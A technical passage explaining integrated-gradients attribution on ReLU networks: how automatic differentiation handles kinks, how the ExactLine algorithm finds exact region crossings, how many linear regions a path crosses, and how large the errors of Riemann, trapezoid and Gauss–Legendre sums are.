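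Deep learning libraries still compute a gradient here. They use automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to one operation after another and needs a value for the slope of ReLU at zero, usually ReLU'(0) = 0. With that choice, the computed gradient is (1, 0) all along the path if the function is written as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the attributions are also (1, 0). If it is written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the attributions are (0, 1).

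Both sets of attributions sum to 1, the correct change in output, so completeness holds. Implementation invariance fails because two ways of writing the same function give opposite attributions. Symmetry also fails because the two features have identical roles and values but receive different attributions.

No other value for ReLU'(0) solves the problem. If the value is c, the two expressions give (1 − c, c) and (c, 1 − c), which agree only for c = 1/2. But ReLU(ReLU(z)) is the same function as ReLU(z), and the chain rule gives it slope c² at zero instead of c. The two slopes are equal only if c is 0 or 1.

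Replacing the ReLUs with a smooth function does not give unique attributions for a path along a kink either. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, which approaches ReLU as β grows. They prove that the smoothed network's attributions approach the original's, provided that the path spends almost none of its length on the kinks. That condition fails for max(x₁, x₂) on the diagonal. Softplus has slope 1/2 at zero for every β, so the smoothed attributions are always (1/2, 1/2). This even split comes from the symmetry of softplus. A smoothing with slope 1/4 at zero would give (3/4, 1/4) or (1/4, 3/4), depending on how the programmer wrote max in terms of ReLU.

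Automatic differentiation can give wrong attributions even when the function has no kink. On the same path, the affine function x₁ − x₂, written as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), has attributions (1, −1), but automatic differentiation with ReLU'(0) = 0 gives (0, 0). The total is again correct, so a completeness check would not reveal the error. The computed gradient is reliable only if the path does not run along the boundary of any individual ReLU, including boundaries where the output has no kink.

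### Why completeness survives

The original proof of completeness did not cover such cases. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that the function is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this assumption is too weak even for functions of one variable. Cantor's staircase is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero at almost every point, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1.

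They repair the proof by requiring the function to be Lipschitz and differentiable at almost every point of the path. Lipschitz means that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. A ReLU network always meets this condition, because it is continuous and has finitely many affine pieces, each with a limited slope. Cantor's staircase, the counterexample to the original proof, therefore doesn't apply to ReLU networks.

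The condition on the path rules out some straight lines. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere in the input space, but a line has zero volume in two or more dimensions, so the function can be non-differentiable at every point on it. For example, max(x₁, x₂) is not differentiable anywhere on the diagonal x₁ = x₂.

The total is still right there, and a more general kind of gradient explains why. *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2019) defines a conservative field, which assigns to each input a set of vectors instead of a single gradient. The definition requires the chain rule to hold for all of these vectors along any reasonably well-behaved curve, including every straight path. At almost every point of the curve, f must change at the rate v·d for every vector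 v in the set, where d is the curve's direction. Whichever of these vectors the software returns, it gives the right rate of change, and these rates integrate to f(x) − f(x').

Bolte and Pauwels prove that automatic differentiation produces vectors from a conservative field. *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026) restates this result for semialgebraic functions, which are defined by polynomial equations and inequalities and include ReLU networks.

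The gradient of max(x₁, x₂) is (1, 0) on one side of the boundary x₁ = x₂ and (0, 1) on the other. These gradients differ by (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the boundary. A path along the boundary moves parallel to (1, 1), so both gradients give the same rate of change in the output. The choice between them affects only how much of that change is attributed to each feature.

### Jumps in the attributions

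Moving the input slightly off the diagonal makes integrated gradients well defined, but the attributions depend on which side it moves to. At (1 + ε, 1), x₁ is larger along the whole path, so the attributions are (1 + ε, 0). At (1, 1 + ε), x₂ is larger, so they are (0, 1 + ε). The two inputs have the same output and can be arbitrarily close, but the entire attribution switches from one feature to the other.

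Lundstrom and colleagues prove that integrated gradients can fail to be Lipschitz in the input when the network contains ReLU or max functions. Their counterexample is max(y₂ − y₁, y₁ − y₂), the absolute difference between the two features, with baseline (0, 0). At the inputs (1, 1 + ε/2) and (1, 1 − ε/2), the attributions to y₁ are −1 and 1. (The published proof reverses these signs, which does not affect the argument.) The gap stays at 2 however small ε becomes, so the attributions are not even continuous. The output at both inputs is only ε/2, because the attributions to the two features are large but nearly cancel.

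For a function with a smooth gradient, they prove that such jumps cannot happen. If the i-th partial derivative never exceeds M in size, and the gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, then the attribution to feature i is Lipschitz with constant at most

M + |bᵢ − aᵢ|L/2,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the ends of the feature's range. M accounts for the change in the distance that multiplies the average gradient, and the other term accounts for the change in the gradients themselves. The factor 1/2 appears because moving the input by some distance moves the point at α by only α times that distance, which averages to half. For a softplus network, L generally grows with β, so the bound gives less and less protection as the network approaches one with ReLUs.

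A ReLU network's attributions can jump only at inputs whose path has a segment lying in a boundary between linear regions. If the path only crosses boundaries, moving the input slightly shifts the crossing points slightly, and the attributions change continuously.

Whether a path can have such a stretch depends largely on the baseline. Each flat piece of a boundary lies in a hyperplane, and a straight path with a stretch inside a hyperplane lies entirely in it, including the baseline. A network has only finitely many of these hyperplanes, so a randomly perturbed baseline avoids them all with probability 1. The attributions are then well defined but no less arbitrary. For max(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 1), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (δ, 0) gives the attributions (1 − δ, 0), while moving it to (0, δ) gives (0, 1 − δ).

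Max-pooling can produce this kind of tie with common image baselines, which are not random. Suppose a pooling layer after the first convolution compares one filter's responses at two neighbouring positions. The filter has the same weights and bias at both positions, so the responses are equal on any image of uniform colour, including a black baseline. If the input photograph has a flat area there, such as an overexposed sky, the responses are also equal at the input and at every point in between. The software selects one position as the maximum, and the credit that passes through that window goes to the pixels under that position. Since the tied positions are neighbours, the choice mostly moves credit between nearby pixels.

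## How are the crossing points found, and how many are there?

Evaluating the segment sum requires the crossing points. Sotoudeh and Thakur find them with an algorithm called ExactLine, which passes the whole path through the network one layer at a time and cuts it wherever a unit switches on or off.

### Sending a line through the layers

An affine layer maps a straight segment to a straight segment, so it adds no crossings. The layer's outputs at the segment's two endpoints determine its output at every point in between.

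A ReLU layer receives a vector that moves in a straight line from some Q to some R. If t runs from 0 to 1 along this line, the input to unit i is Qᵢ + t(Rᵢ − Qᵢ), which is zero at

t = −Qᵢ / (Rᵢ − Qᵢ).

If Qᵢ and Rᵢ have opposite signs, this t lies between 0 and 1 and the unit switches there. If they have the same sign, t falls outside that range or does not exist, and the unit keeps its state. ExactLine solves the equation for every unit, keeps the values of t between 0 and 1, sorts them and cuts the segment at each one. No unit switches within a piece, so the layer's output moves in a straight line there. ExactLine then treats each output piece as a new segment for the next layer.

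In later layers, ExactLine locates each crossing as a fraction t of the way along a piece. Affine maps preserve ratios along a line, so if the piece runs from α = a to α = b, the crossing lies at α = a + t(b − a). If a layer maps an entire piece to a single point, for example because all the layer's units are off, no later unit can switch between on and off within that piece, so ExactLine does not split it further.

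When the last ReLU layer is done, the algorithm takes one gradient at the midpoint of each segment. The midpoint is the furthest from both crossings, so rounding is least likely to push it into a neighbouring region. In pseudocode:

```
points = [(α = 0, v = x'), (α = 1, v = x)]

for each layer:
    if the layer is affine:
        apply it to every v
    if the layer is ReLU:
        for each pair of neighbours (a, Q) and (b, R):
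            for each unit i where Q_i and R_i have opposite signs:
                t = -Q_i / (R_i - Q_i)
                add the point (a + t(b - a), Q + t(R - Q))
        sort the points by α and remove duplicates
        apply ReLU to every v

IG = 0
for each pair of neighbouring values a and b of α:
    g = gradient of f at x' + ((a + b)/2)(x - x')
    IG = IG + (b - a)(x - x') ⊙ g
```

The total work is at most about one forward pass and one gradient evaluation per segment, since every point on the list passes through the remaining layers and every segment needs a gradient. In a network with skip connections, the program must also keep the values on both branches at every point until the branches meet again.

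One NeurIPS reviewer of Sotoudeh and Thakur's paper described the algorithm as a repeated application of the most straightforward method, and reasonably doubted that it was new. In the same year, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) used the same layer-by-layer splitting to count regions along lines in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, though they were studying how complex a function a network computes, not attributing its output to its inputs.

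### A two-layer example

The following network has two hidden layers of two units each:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 1)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3)
h₃ = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5)
h₄ = ReLU(h₂ − 1.5)
f = 4h₃ + 2h₄

Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (4, 2). At the baseline, the inputs to h₁ and h₂ are −1 and −3. At the end of the path both are 3. The formula gives a zero at 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25 for h₁ and at 3/(3 + 3) = 0.5 for h₂, so the first layer cuts the path into three pieces. Passing the four endpoints through the first ReLU layer and the second affine layer gives these values:

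| α | h₁, h₂ | Input to h₃ | Input to h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0, 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 3, 3 | −3.5 | 1.5 |

On the piece from 0 to 0.25, nothing changes after the first layer, so the second layer adds no cut. On the piece from 0.25 to 0.5, the input to h₃ rises from −0.5 to 0.5 and reaches zero halfway along, at α = 0.375. On the piece from 0.5 to 1, the same input falls from 0.5 to −3.5 and reaches zero after one eighth of the piece, at α = 0.5625. The input to h₄ rises from −1.5 to 1.5 on this last piece and reaches zero at its middle, α = 0.75.

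The path therefore has five crossings and six segments:

| Segment | Units that are on | Gradient | Contribution to x₁ | Contribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | h₁ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | h₁, h₃ | (4, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.5625 | h₁, h₂, h₃ | (−4, −8) | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5625 to 0.75 | h₁, h₂ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 to 1 | h₁, h₂, h₄ | (2, 2) | 2 | 1 |
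| Whole path | | | 3 | 0 |

The attributions (3, 0) add up to 3, the change in the output. The network has four units but the path has five crossings, because h₃ turns on and later turns off. A first-layer unit can't switch twice, since its boundary is a hyperplane and a straight line crosses a hyperplane at most once. The boundary of h₃ bends where h₂ turns on, so the path can cross it twice.

### Max-pooling

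A max-pooling window returns its largest entry, and the path crosses a boundary when a different entry becomes the largest. Each entry changes linearly along a segment. If entry m is the largest now, entry i draws level with it at

t = (Qᵢ − Qₘ) / ((Rₘ − Qₘ) − (Rᵢ − Qᵢ)).

For every entry other than the current maximum, Sotoudeh and Thakur compute the t at which it equals that maximum. They take the earliest such t beyond the current point, make the corresponding entry the new maximum, and repeat.

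Suppose a window's three entries are 4 − 4t, 2 and 4t − 1. The entry 4 − 4t is the largest until the constant 2 overtakes it at t = 0.5, and 4t − 1 overtakes the constant at t = 0.75. The entries 4 − 4t and 4t − 1 are also equal at t = 0.625, but both are then 1.5, so the constant 2 is still the largest. Comparing all pairs would add an unnecessary cut there, while following the maximum would not.

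When two entries tie for the maximum at the start, the published pseudocode can follow the wrong one, because it accepts only overtaking points strictly after the current point. For example, with the entries t, 2t and 5t − 1, the first two tie at t = 0, and 2t is then the maximum until 5t − 1 overtakes it at t = 1/3. If the program starts with t as the maximum, it finds a crossing at t = 1/4 instead. Such ties are common with a black baseline, as the earlier pooling example showed. Choosing the fastest-growing of the tied entries fixes the problem. None of the networks in the experiments had max-pooling layers, so the problem doesn't affect the paper's results.

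Each window of s entries takes up to about s² operations, because the algorithm compares all the entries again after every change of maximum. When a ReLU follows the pooling layer, many of these changes don't matter, because the ReLU returns zero whenever the largest entry is negative, whichever entry that is. Sotoudeh and Thakur also give a version that treats the two layers together and skips those changes.

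### Walking from one region to the next

The crossings can also be found in order along the path. The activation pattern at a given point is known, and as long as it stays fixed, the input to every unit, at any depth, is an affine function of α. Solving for the zero of each function gives candidates for the next crossing. The nearest candidate ahead is always a real crossing, since no unit switches before it. The later ones may not be, because they were computed with a pattern that changes at that crossing. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* uses a step like this in a method for recovering a network's weights from its outputs.

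In the two-layer example, the input to h₃ just after α = 0.375 is 4α − 1.5. This increases with α, so h₃ appears to stay on for the rest of the path. The nearest candidate crossing is for h₂, at α = 0.5. Once h₂ turns on, the input to h₃ becomes 4.5 − 8α. This reaches zero at α = 0.5625, which is now the nearest candidate.

Walking uses little memory because it needs the activations at only one point at a time. Each step requires every unit's current input and its rate of change, which takes roughly two forward passes. The steps must run one after another, whereas ExactLine can process thousands of points in a layer at once, which suits parallel hardware better. Right after a crossing, the input of the unit that switched is almost zero, and rounding can give it the wrong sign, so the program may find the same crossing again. Flipping the unit's recorded state is safer than recomputing it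 from its input.

### Why bends in the output are not enough

Because integrated gradients explains only the output, one approach is to look only for the points where a plot of the output against α bends. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* has a routine for this, because its method assumes no access to the network's internals. The routine keeps an ordered list of points on a line and compares the output's slope on either side of each interior point. If the slopes agree, it drops the point; otherwise, it adds two more points nearby. The list converges on the bends by a form of binary search. The routine can miss a bump that lies entirely between neighbouring points, because the output at those points may be the same with or without the bump.

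In the earlier example, two units switch together and their effects cancel, so even a perfect search for bends would miss the crossing. This is why ExactLine cuts the path where a unit's input changes sign.

Exact cancellations are rare in networks with random weights. Hanin and Rolnick prove that if the weights and biases have continuous distributions, with probability 1 the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches and a chain of active units connects it to the output. Cancellations are more likely to come from structure, such as tied weights or features with the same value in the baseline and the input.

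The gradient can change when a unit switches only if the chain of active units is present. In the two-layer example, h₁ turns on at α = 0.25 while h₃ and h₄ are both off, so the gradient is zero on both sides. h₃ and h₄ stay off when the weights change slightly, so the gradient stays the same across the crossing for a set of parameters with positive measure. Some accounts leave this condition out. The example contradicts *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), which assumes that the slopes always differ between two regions whose patterns differ in one unit, and describes this as true for all parameters outside a set of measure zero.

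ExactLine's partition can thus be finer than the attributions require, at the cost of one extra gradient evaluation for each unnecessary cut.

### Running time, memory and rounding

*SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) reports timings for a tool that includes ExactLine. On a desktop processor with 32 GB of memory, 100 lines took 20.8 seconds for the small convolutional network, 183.3 for the medium one and 615.5 for the big one. The table below lists the average time per line beside the average number of segments that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured in 2019 on paths from a black baseline to an image in the CIFAR-10 dataset.

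| Network | Seconds per line | Mean number of segments |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.21 | 2,583 |
| Medium | 1.83 | 3,579 |
| Big | 6.16 | 14,065 |

If the timed lines had about as many segments as these averages, finding the crossings took less than a millisecond per segment. This doesn't include the time spent computing gradients. Computing exact integrated gradients for the big network takes about 14,000 gradient evaluations per image, and in the 2019 experiments, computing gradients took much of the running time in the cases that lasted minutes.

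In 2019, ExactLine took over an hour on large networks for ImageNet, a dataset of full-size photographs. Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute this to the networks' very large max-pooling layers, which took up most of the computation.

Memory is also a problem at that size, because ExactLine stores a full layer of activations for every point on its list. A layer with 64 channels of 224 × 224 positions has 3.2 million activations, which occupy about 13 MB in single precision. Ten thousand points would need about 130 GB, which is consistent with the hundreds of gigabytes that Sotoudeh and Thakur often saw. When memory runs low, their program divides the path into shorter stretches and processes them separately. This doesn't change the result, because the segment sum is additive.

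These figures come from code that ran only on CPUs. *SyReNN*, a later journal version by Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur, adds a GPU implementation that uses Nvidia's libraries to evaluate the network and does part of the splitting on the GPU. The GPU code has its own public repository. The original code, which includes ExactLine, is in 95616ARG's *SyReNN* repository. That code handles two-dimensional slices of the input space as well as lines, but integrated gradients needs only lines.

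The sum is exact in real arithmetic, but in a program, floating-point rounding slightly misplaces the crossings. If a crossing with gradient jump J moves by a small amount δ, the attribution to feature i changes by |δ × (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × Jᵢ|. In the two-layer example, the jump at α = 0.5 is (−8, −8), and x₁ changes by 4 over the path, so misplacing that crossing by one millionth changes the attribution to x₁ by about 0.00003.

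Rounding can also swap two crossings that lie very close together, or create a segment of almost zero length. The gradient on such a segment may be wrong, but it is multiplied by the segment's tiny length. Sotoudeh and Thakur found the errors small in practice. For cases that require certainty, they suggest computing with exact fractions, or finding the crossings in floating point and confirming them with higher precision.

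### The worst case

A layer of d units can cut one segment into at most d + 1 pieces, because each unit's input crosses zero at most once along the segment. The next layer can cut each of those pieces into d + 1 more, so l layers produce at most (d + 1)ˡ segments, which Sotoudeh and Thakur write as O(dˡ). The two-layer example has 6 segments, and its limit is 9. Max-pooling layers raise the limit, because which of a window's s entries is largest can change up to s − 1 times along each segment.

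The bound is polynomial in the width for a fixed depth and exponential in the depth, and it applies only to a line. Counting regions in the whole input space is much harder. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can count them, even for one hidden layer, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard.

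The number of crossing points can grow exponentially with depth in specially built networks. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output back into the same function gives two peaks, since the intermediate value passes through the whole range from 0 to 1 twice. Each further repetition doubles the number of peaks. Hanin and Rolnick cite a construction of this kind by Matus Telgarsky that produces a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth using only 3n + 4 units.

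But the doubling requires every peak and trough to have exactly the right value. If a peak is too low, it may not reach the next layer's fold, so that layer adds no new teeth there. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the weights and biases of such a network, most of the teeth disappeared.

### The average at initialisation

Hanin and Rolnick prove that for randomly initialised networks, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of units and the length of the segment. The same holds for any fixed curve, so the result also applies to attribution methods that use other paths.

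The reason is clearest for a single unit. Let z(α) be the unit's input without its own bias, so that the unit switches when z(α) equals some threshold b, the negative of its bias. Over a short step dα, z sweeps across an interval of length |z'(α)| dα. The unit switches if b lies in that interval, which has probability |z'(α)| ρ(z(α)) dα, where ρ is the probability density of b. Integrating over the path and adding up the units gives

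expected number of switches = Σ ∫₀¹ E[ |z'(α)| ρ(z(α)) ] dα,

with one term in the sum for each unit. Hanin and Rolnick's formula also leaves out switches that no chain of active units connects to the output, because they are counting changes in the gradient. In either case, if z doesn't change too fast on average and the thresholds aren't concentrated too tightly, each unit adds at most a constant number of crossings. Later layers do not multiply the crossings of earlier ones, as they can in the worst case.

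In a network with three hidden layers of 64 units, the worst-case bound allows 65³, or 274,625, segments. An average of one crossing per unit would give only 193.

The proof is for fully connected networks, but Hanin and Rolnick note that the upper bound extends to other feed-forward connections. Convolutional layers share one bias among many units, so the units' crossings are dependent. This dependence affects how much the count varies between networks, but not the argument about the average, because expected values add even for dependent quantities.

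The number of crossing points grows in proportion to the number of units only if the constant per unit stays fixed. For a standard initialisation, Hanin and Rolnick's upper bound on the average gradient contains the factor exp(C Σ 1/nⱼ), where nⱼ is the width of layer j and C is a constant. If all layers have width n, the exponent is proportional to the depth divided by n. The theorem therefore gives the strongest guarantee for networks whose width grows with their depth. It doesn't rule out many more crossing points per unit in deep, narrow networks.

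### Counts in trained networks

To see what happens during training, Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The networks reached 95–98% accuracy on test images. In each of six runs, they took 100 lines through the origin and a randomly chosen training image, and counted exactly how many regions each line crossed.

The ratio of regions to units was very close to 1 for every network at initialisation. It fell slightly early in training, then rose again, and stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value over 20 epochs.

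The lines in this experiment resemble integrated-gradients paths with a black baseline because both include the origin, which represents a black image. But Hanin and Rolnick counted regions on the infinite line, while the path covers only the segment from the origin to the image. Barring coincidences, a first-layer unit has exactly one zero on an infinite line through the origin, so the first-layer ratio is 1 whatever the weights are.

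The initialisation also places most of these zeros very close to the black image. The biases had a standard deviation of only 0.001, while for a typical MNIST digit with pixel values between 0 and 1, the weighted sum w·x entering a first-layer unit has a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The unit switches at α = −b/(w·x), where b here is its bias, so about half the first-layer zeros lie within 0.002 of α = 0. Around half of all the zeros are at negative α, outside the path. Before training, nearly all of the path from black to the image therefore has no first-layer crossings. Training can change the biases and spread the crossings out, but the published ratios don't show where on the line they end up.

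Hanin and Rolnick also measured the distance from inputs to the nearest boundary in any direction. Across 10,000 random inputs, the average stayed roughly between 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of units throughout training. For a network with 192 units, that is between 0.002 and 0.008, whereas the distance from a black image to a typical digit is about 9. So the gradient at an input is exact only very close to it.

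A small replication in *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions* (Qi and Wei, 2023) gives weak additional support. Qi and Wei trained three small networks ten times each on two-dimensional toy data and again found that the number of regions along lines stayed roughly proportional to the number of units. But they also found that training can greatly change the number of regions over a two-dimensional area. In a network with three layers of 32 units, 50,000 epochs on 500 randomly labelled points raised the count from 1,151 to 4,212. With 10,000 such points, which the network failed to fit, the count fell from 1,152 to 35.

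The CIFAR-10 averages of 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 segments are more directly relevant, because Sotoudeh and Thakur measured them on integrated-gradients paths in trained networks. They mention running ExactLine on networks with more than 60,000 units. If the big network is that size, its paths average fewer than one crossing for every four units. This fits their observation that most units are stable, meaning that they stay on or stay off along the whole line. One weakness of the averages is that they exclude, as outliers, images on which sampling needed more than 1,000 points to become accurate. Another is that the paper doesn't report how much the counts vary between images, although a reviewer had asked.

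How a network is trained also affects the count. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a misclassification. One method, PGD, repeatedly searches for such inputs and trains on them. The other, DiffAI, trains the network to satisfy provable limits on its output around each training image. The same change in input crossed up to five times fewer boundaries in the robust networks, and the reduction was larger with DiffAI. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether having fewer regions makes a network robust or results from robustness.

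These comparisons used short lines around test images, so the factor of five may not hold for the much longer path from a baseline. The number of crossings also depends on direction. In ordinary networks on one of the two datasets, the median line towards an adversarial example had 1.36 times as many segments per unit of length as a random line. The crossings in the adversarial direction mattered, since on average over the path to the adversarial example, the gradient differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250%.

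With one crossing for every four units, a network with ten million ReLUs would have about 2.5 million segments on a path, and exact attribution would need a gradient for each. This extrapolation may be far too high, since Sotoudeh and Thakur mention only thousands of points on ImageNet-sized networks. The rate could also vary with depth, architecture and training. Running ExactLine without computing any gradients would give the number of segments for a given network and show whether the exact sum is feasible.

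## What error does a Riemann sum make on a ReLU network?

When a path has too many segments to sum exactly, the usual alternative is a Riemann sum, which averages the gradient over sampled points. Captum, a PyTorch library, uses 50 points by default, according to its *Integrated Gradients* page. On a ReLU network, the gradient of a logit along the path is a step function, so the Riemann sum's error has an exact formula.

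### The error from each crossing

A Riemann sum with m equal steps divides the path into intervals of length h = 1/m. The left sum takes the gradient at 0, h, 2h, ..., 1 − h and uses each value for the whole interval that follows.

Suppose the gradient jumps by Jₖ at a crossing point αₖ that lies between two samples. The samples before αₖ don't include the jump and the samples after it do, so the left sum is the same as if the jump had happened at the next multiple of h. Let the delay δₖ be the distance from αₖ to that point. In the exact attribution, Jₖ has weight 1 − αₖ, the length of path it affects. In the left sum its weight is 1 − αₖ − δₖ. The gradient at the baseline has weight 1 in both, so it cancels, leaving

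left sum − IG = −(x − x') ⊙ Σₖ δₖJₖ.

The errors of the other common rules depend on the same jumps, but with different weights. The right sum samples at h, 2h, …, 1. The trapezoid rule averages the left and right sums, and the midpoint rule samples the middle of each interval.

| Rule | Error in the average gradient from one jump J | Largest possible size |
|---|---|---|
| Left sum | −δJ | h × the size of J |
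| Right sum | (h − δ)J | h × the size of J |
| Trapezoid | (h/2 − δ)J | h/2 × the size of J |
| Midpoint | −δJ if δ is at most h/2, otherwise (h − δ)J | h/2 × the size of J |

A sample can also land exactly on a crossing. If the unit turns on there and the software sets ReLU'(0) = 0, the sample still has the old gradient, so the delay is h instead of 0 for the left and right sums.

The earlier example with three ReLUs has jumps (−1, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and x − x' = (2, 1). With m = 5, the next samples come at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the delays are 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. The jumps multiplied by their delays add up to (0.05, 0.4), so the left sum's error is (−0.1, −0.4).

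| Rule, m = 5 | Attributions | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Left sum | (0.4, 1.6) | (−0.1, −0.4) |
| Right sum | (0.8, 2.8) | (0.3, 0.8) |
| Trapezoid | (0.6, 2.2) | (0.1, 0.2) |
| Midpoint | (0, 1.6) | (−0.5, −0.4) |
| Exact | (0.5, 2) | |

The midpoint rule does badly for x₁ because its third sample lands on the crossing at 0.5 and misses the jump there. With m = 4 the rule is exact, because its samples at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 fall one in each segment and the segments all happen to have length 1/4. If the last crossing came at 0.8 instead of 0.75, the same four gradients would give x₂ an attribution of 2 when the correct value is 1.8. Sotoudeh and Thakur saw similar coincidences on image classifiers, where 5 samples could be very accurate while 4 or 6 were very inaccurate.

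### Bounds for each feature

Adding up the largest possible contributions gives a bound for feature i. For the left and right sums,

|errorᵢ| ≤ h × |xᵢ − x'ᵢ| × Σₖ |Jₖᵢ|,

and for the trapezoid and midpoint rules the bound is half of this. In the example, the absolute jumps add up to 3 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. With m = 5, the bound is 1.2 for both features under the left and right sums and 0.6 under the other two rules. The largest actual errors are 0.8 and 0.5.

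The sum of absolute jumps is the total variation of the gradient entry along the path. Numerical analysts have long had bounds of this form for any function with finite total variation. Dragomir, in *A Generalised Trapezoid Type Inequality for Convex Functions*, quotes one inequality that covers the left, right and trapezoid rules on a single interval and notes that its constant of 1/2 is the best possible. *A refinement of the companion of Ostrowski inequality* (2012) treats the midpoint rule in the same setting. Neither the trapezoid rule nor the midpoint rule is always better. Both do worst when a jump is right next to a sample, which is near an end of the interval for the trapezoid rule and near the middle for the midpoint rule.

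These bounds are more useful for explaining the error than for certifying it. Computing the total variation exactly requires the gradient on every segment, and those gradients, together with the crossing points, are enough to compute the exact attributions.

### The endpoint term

The left sum and the trapezoid rule give every interior sample the same weight and differ only at the ends of the path. If g(0) and g(1) are the gradients at the baseline and the input,

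left sum − trapezoid = (h/2)(x − x') ⊙ (g(0) − g(1)).

Since g(1) − g(0) is the sum of all the jumps, this endpoint term is the error that the left sum would make if every delay were h/2, the average delay. The term is systematic, because it does not depend on where the crossings fall. When a feature's gradient is larger at the input than at the baseline, the term reduces the feature's positive contributions. The trapezoid rule removes the term and leaves only the error caused by delays that differ from h/2, but it requires one more gradient evaluation.

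In the example, the endpoint term is (−0.2, −0.6). Removing it halves the size of the error for x₂, from −0.4 to 0.2. For x₁ it only changes the error from −0.1 to 0.1, because the endpoint term and the remaining error had partly cancelled. Such cancellation can make the trapezoid rule the less accurate choice. Sotoudeh and Thakur found images where this happened for every network they tested, although the trapezoid rule needed fewer samples on average.

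The right sum minus the left sum equals minus twice the endpoint term, so it too depends only on the gradients at the two ends. Close agreement between the sums therefore doesn't show that either is accurate. The exact value is guaranteed to lie between them only if the feature's gradient never switches between rising and falling along the path. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) uses this fact for a network with one layer and a softplus activation. For a ReLU network, the guarantee holds if all of a feature's jumps have the same sign, as they do for x₂ in the example, where the sums are 1.6 and 2.8 and the exact value is 2.

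For the earlier two-layer network, the left and right sums with m = 5 do not enclose the exact attributions, (3, 0). The left sum is (4.8, 0.8) and the right sum is (6.4, 1.6), so both are too high for both features. They are too high because they miss the segment from α = 0.5 to 0.5625, where the gradient is (−4, −8), which lies between the samples at 0.4 and 0.6.

Software can also add a systematic error. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.utils.approximation_methods*, which is copied from Captum according to its comments, places n trapezoid samples 1/(n − 1) apart but gives them weights of 1/n, halved at the ends, so the weights add up to 1 − 1/n instead of 1. With 50 samples, every attribution is 2% smaller in magnitude than the correct trapezoid value, even for an affine function, where the rule should be exact. Multiplying the results by n/(n − 1) corrects this.

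### Why fewer samples than regions can be enough

On the big CIFAR-10 network, each path has roughly 14,000 segments, so a sum with a few hundred samples skips most regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur still found that 269 left-sum samples were enough, on average, to come within 5% of the exact attributions. The bounds above don't explain this, because they assume that every jump causes the largest possible error, all in the same direction.

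For the trapezoid rule, a jump contributes (h/2 − δₖ)Jₖ, which is positive or negative depending on where the crossing falls between two samples. Suppose the delays are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to h. Each contribution then averages to zero, and the standard deviation of the error for feature i is

(h/√12) × |xᵢ − x'ᵢ| × √(Σₖ Jₖᵢ²).

With N jumps of equal size, the worst-case bound grows in proportion to N, while this typical error grows in proportion to √N. For 10,000 jumps, the bound is about 170 times the typical error.

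Suppose the jumps also have random signs. The gradient then typically changes by about G = √N × (the size of one jump) over the path, and the typical trapezoid error is hG/√12 times the distance the feature moves. Replacing every jump with four jumps of half the size changes neither G nor the typical error. In this model, the number of samples needed therefore depends on how much the gradient changes overall, not on how many regions the path crosses. The left sum's typical error is twice as large, at hG/√3 times the same distance. If most jumps had the same sign, the left sum would compare even less favorably, because the endpoint terms would add up.

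Real crossings are not independent, so these formulas describe only a tendency. One unit with a large jump can dominate the sum of squares. Crossings can also bunch, as they do near a black baseline in the untrained networks described earlier, and their delays are then too similar to average out. The two-layer network has only four crossings that change its gradient, which is too few for averaging to help.

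### Gauss–Legendre sampling

The Gauss–Legendre rule is extremely accurate for smooth functions, such as the gradient of a softmax probability within one region. It is the default in Captum, where it is described as the available rule that "approximates the fastest". This advantage disappears when the integrand jumps, because no polynomial approximates a jump closely.

The weights of the rule's n samples add up to 1, so we can lay them end to end along the path as intervals, one per sample. A classical theorem guarantees that each sample lies inside its interval. The sum is therefore the exact integral of a step function in which each crossing has moved slightly, to the interval edge between the samples on either side of it. The error is again the sum of each jump multiplied by the distance its crossing moved.

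Gauss–Legendre intervals are about π/(2n) wide in the middle of the path, compared with 1/n for equal spacing. With 50 samples, the rule can shift a crossing there by up to about 0.016, compared with at most 0.01 for the midpoint rule. The intervals are narrower than 1/n only in roughly the first and last 11% of the path, so the rule can help when most of the gradient change happens close to the baseline or the input. Its error at a jump still shrinks only in proportion to 1/n.

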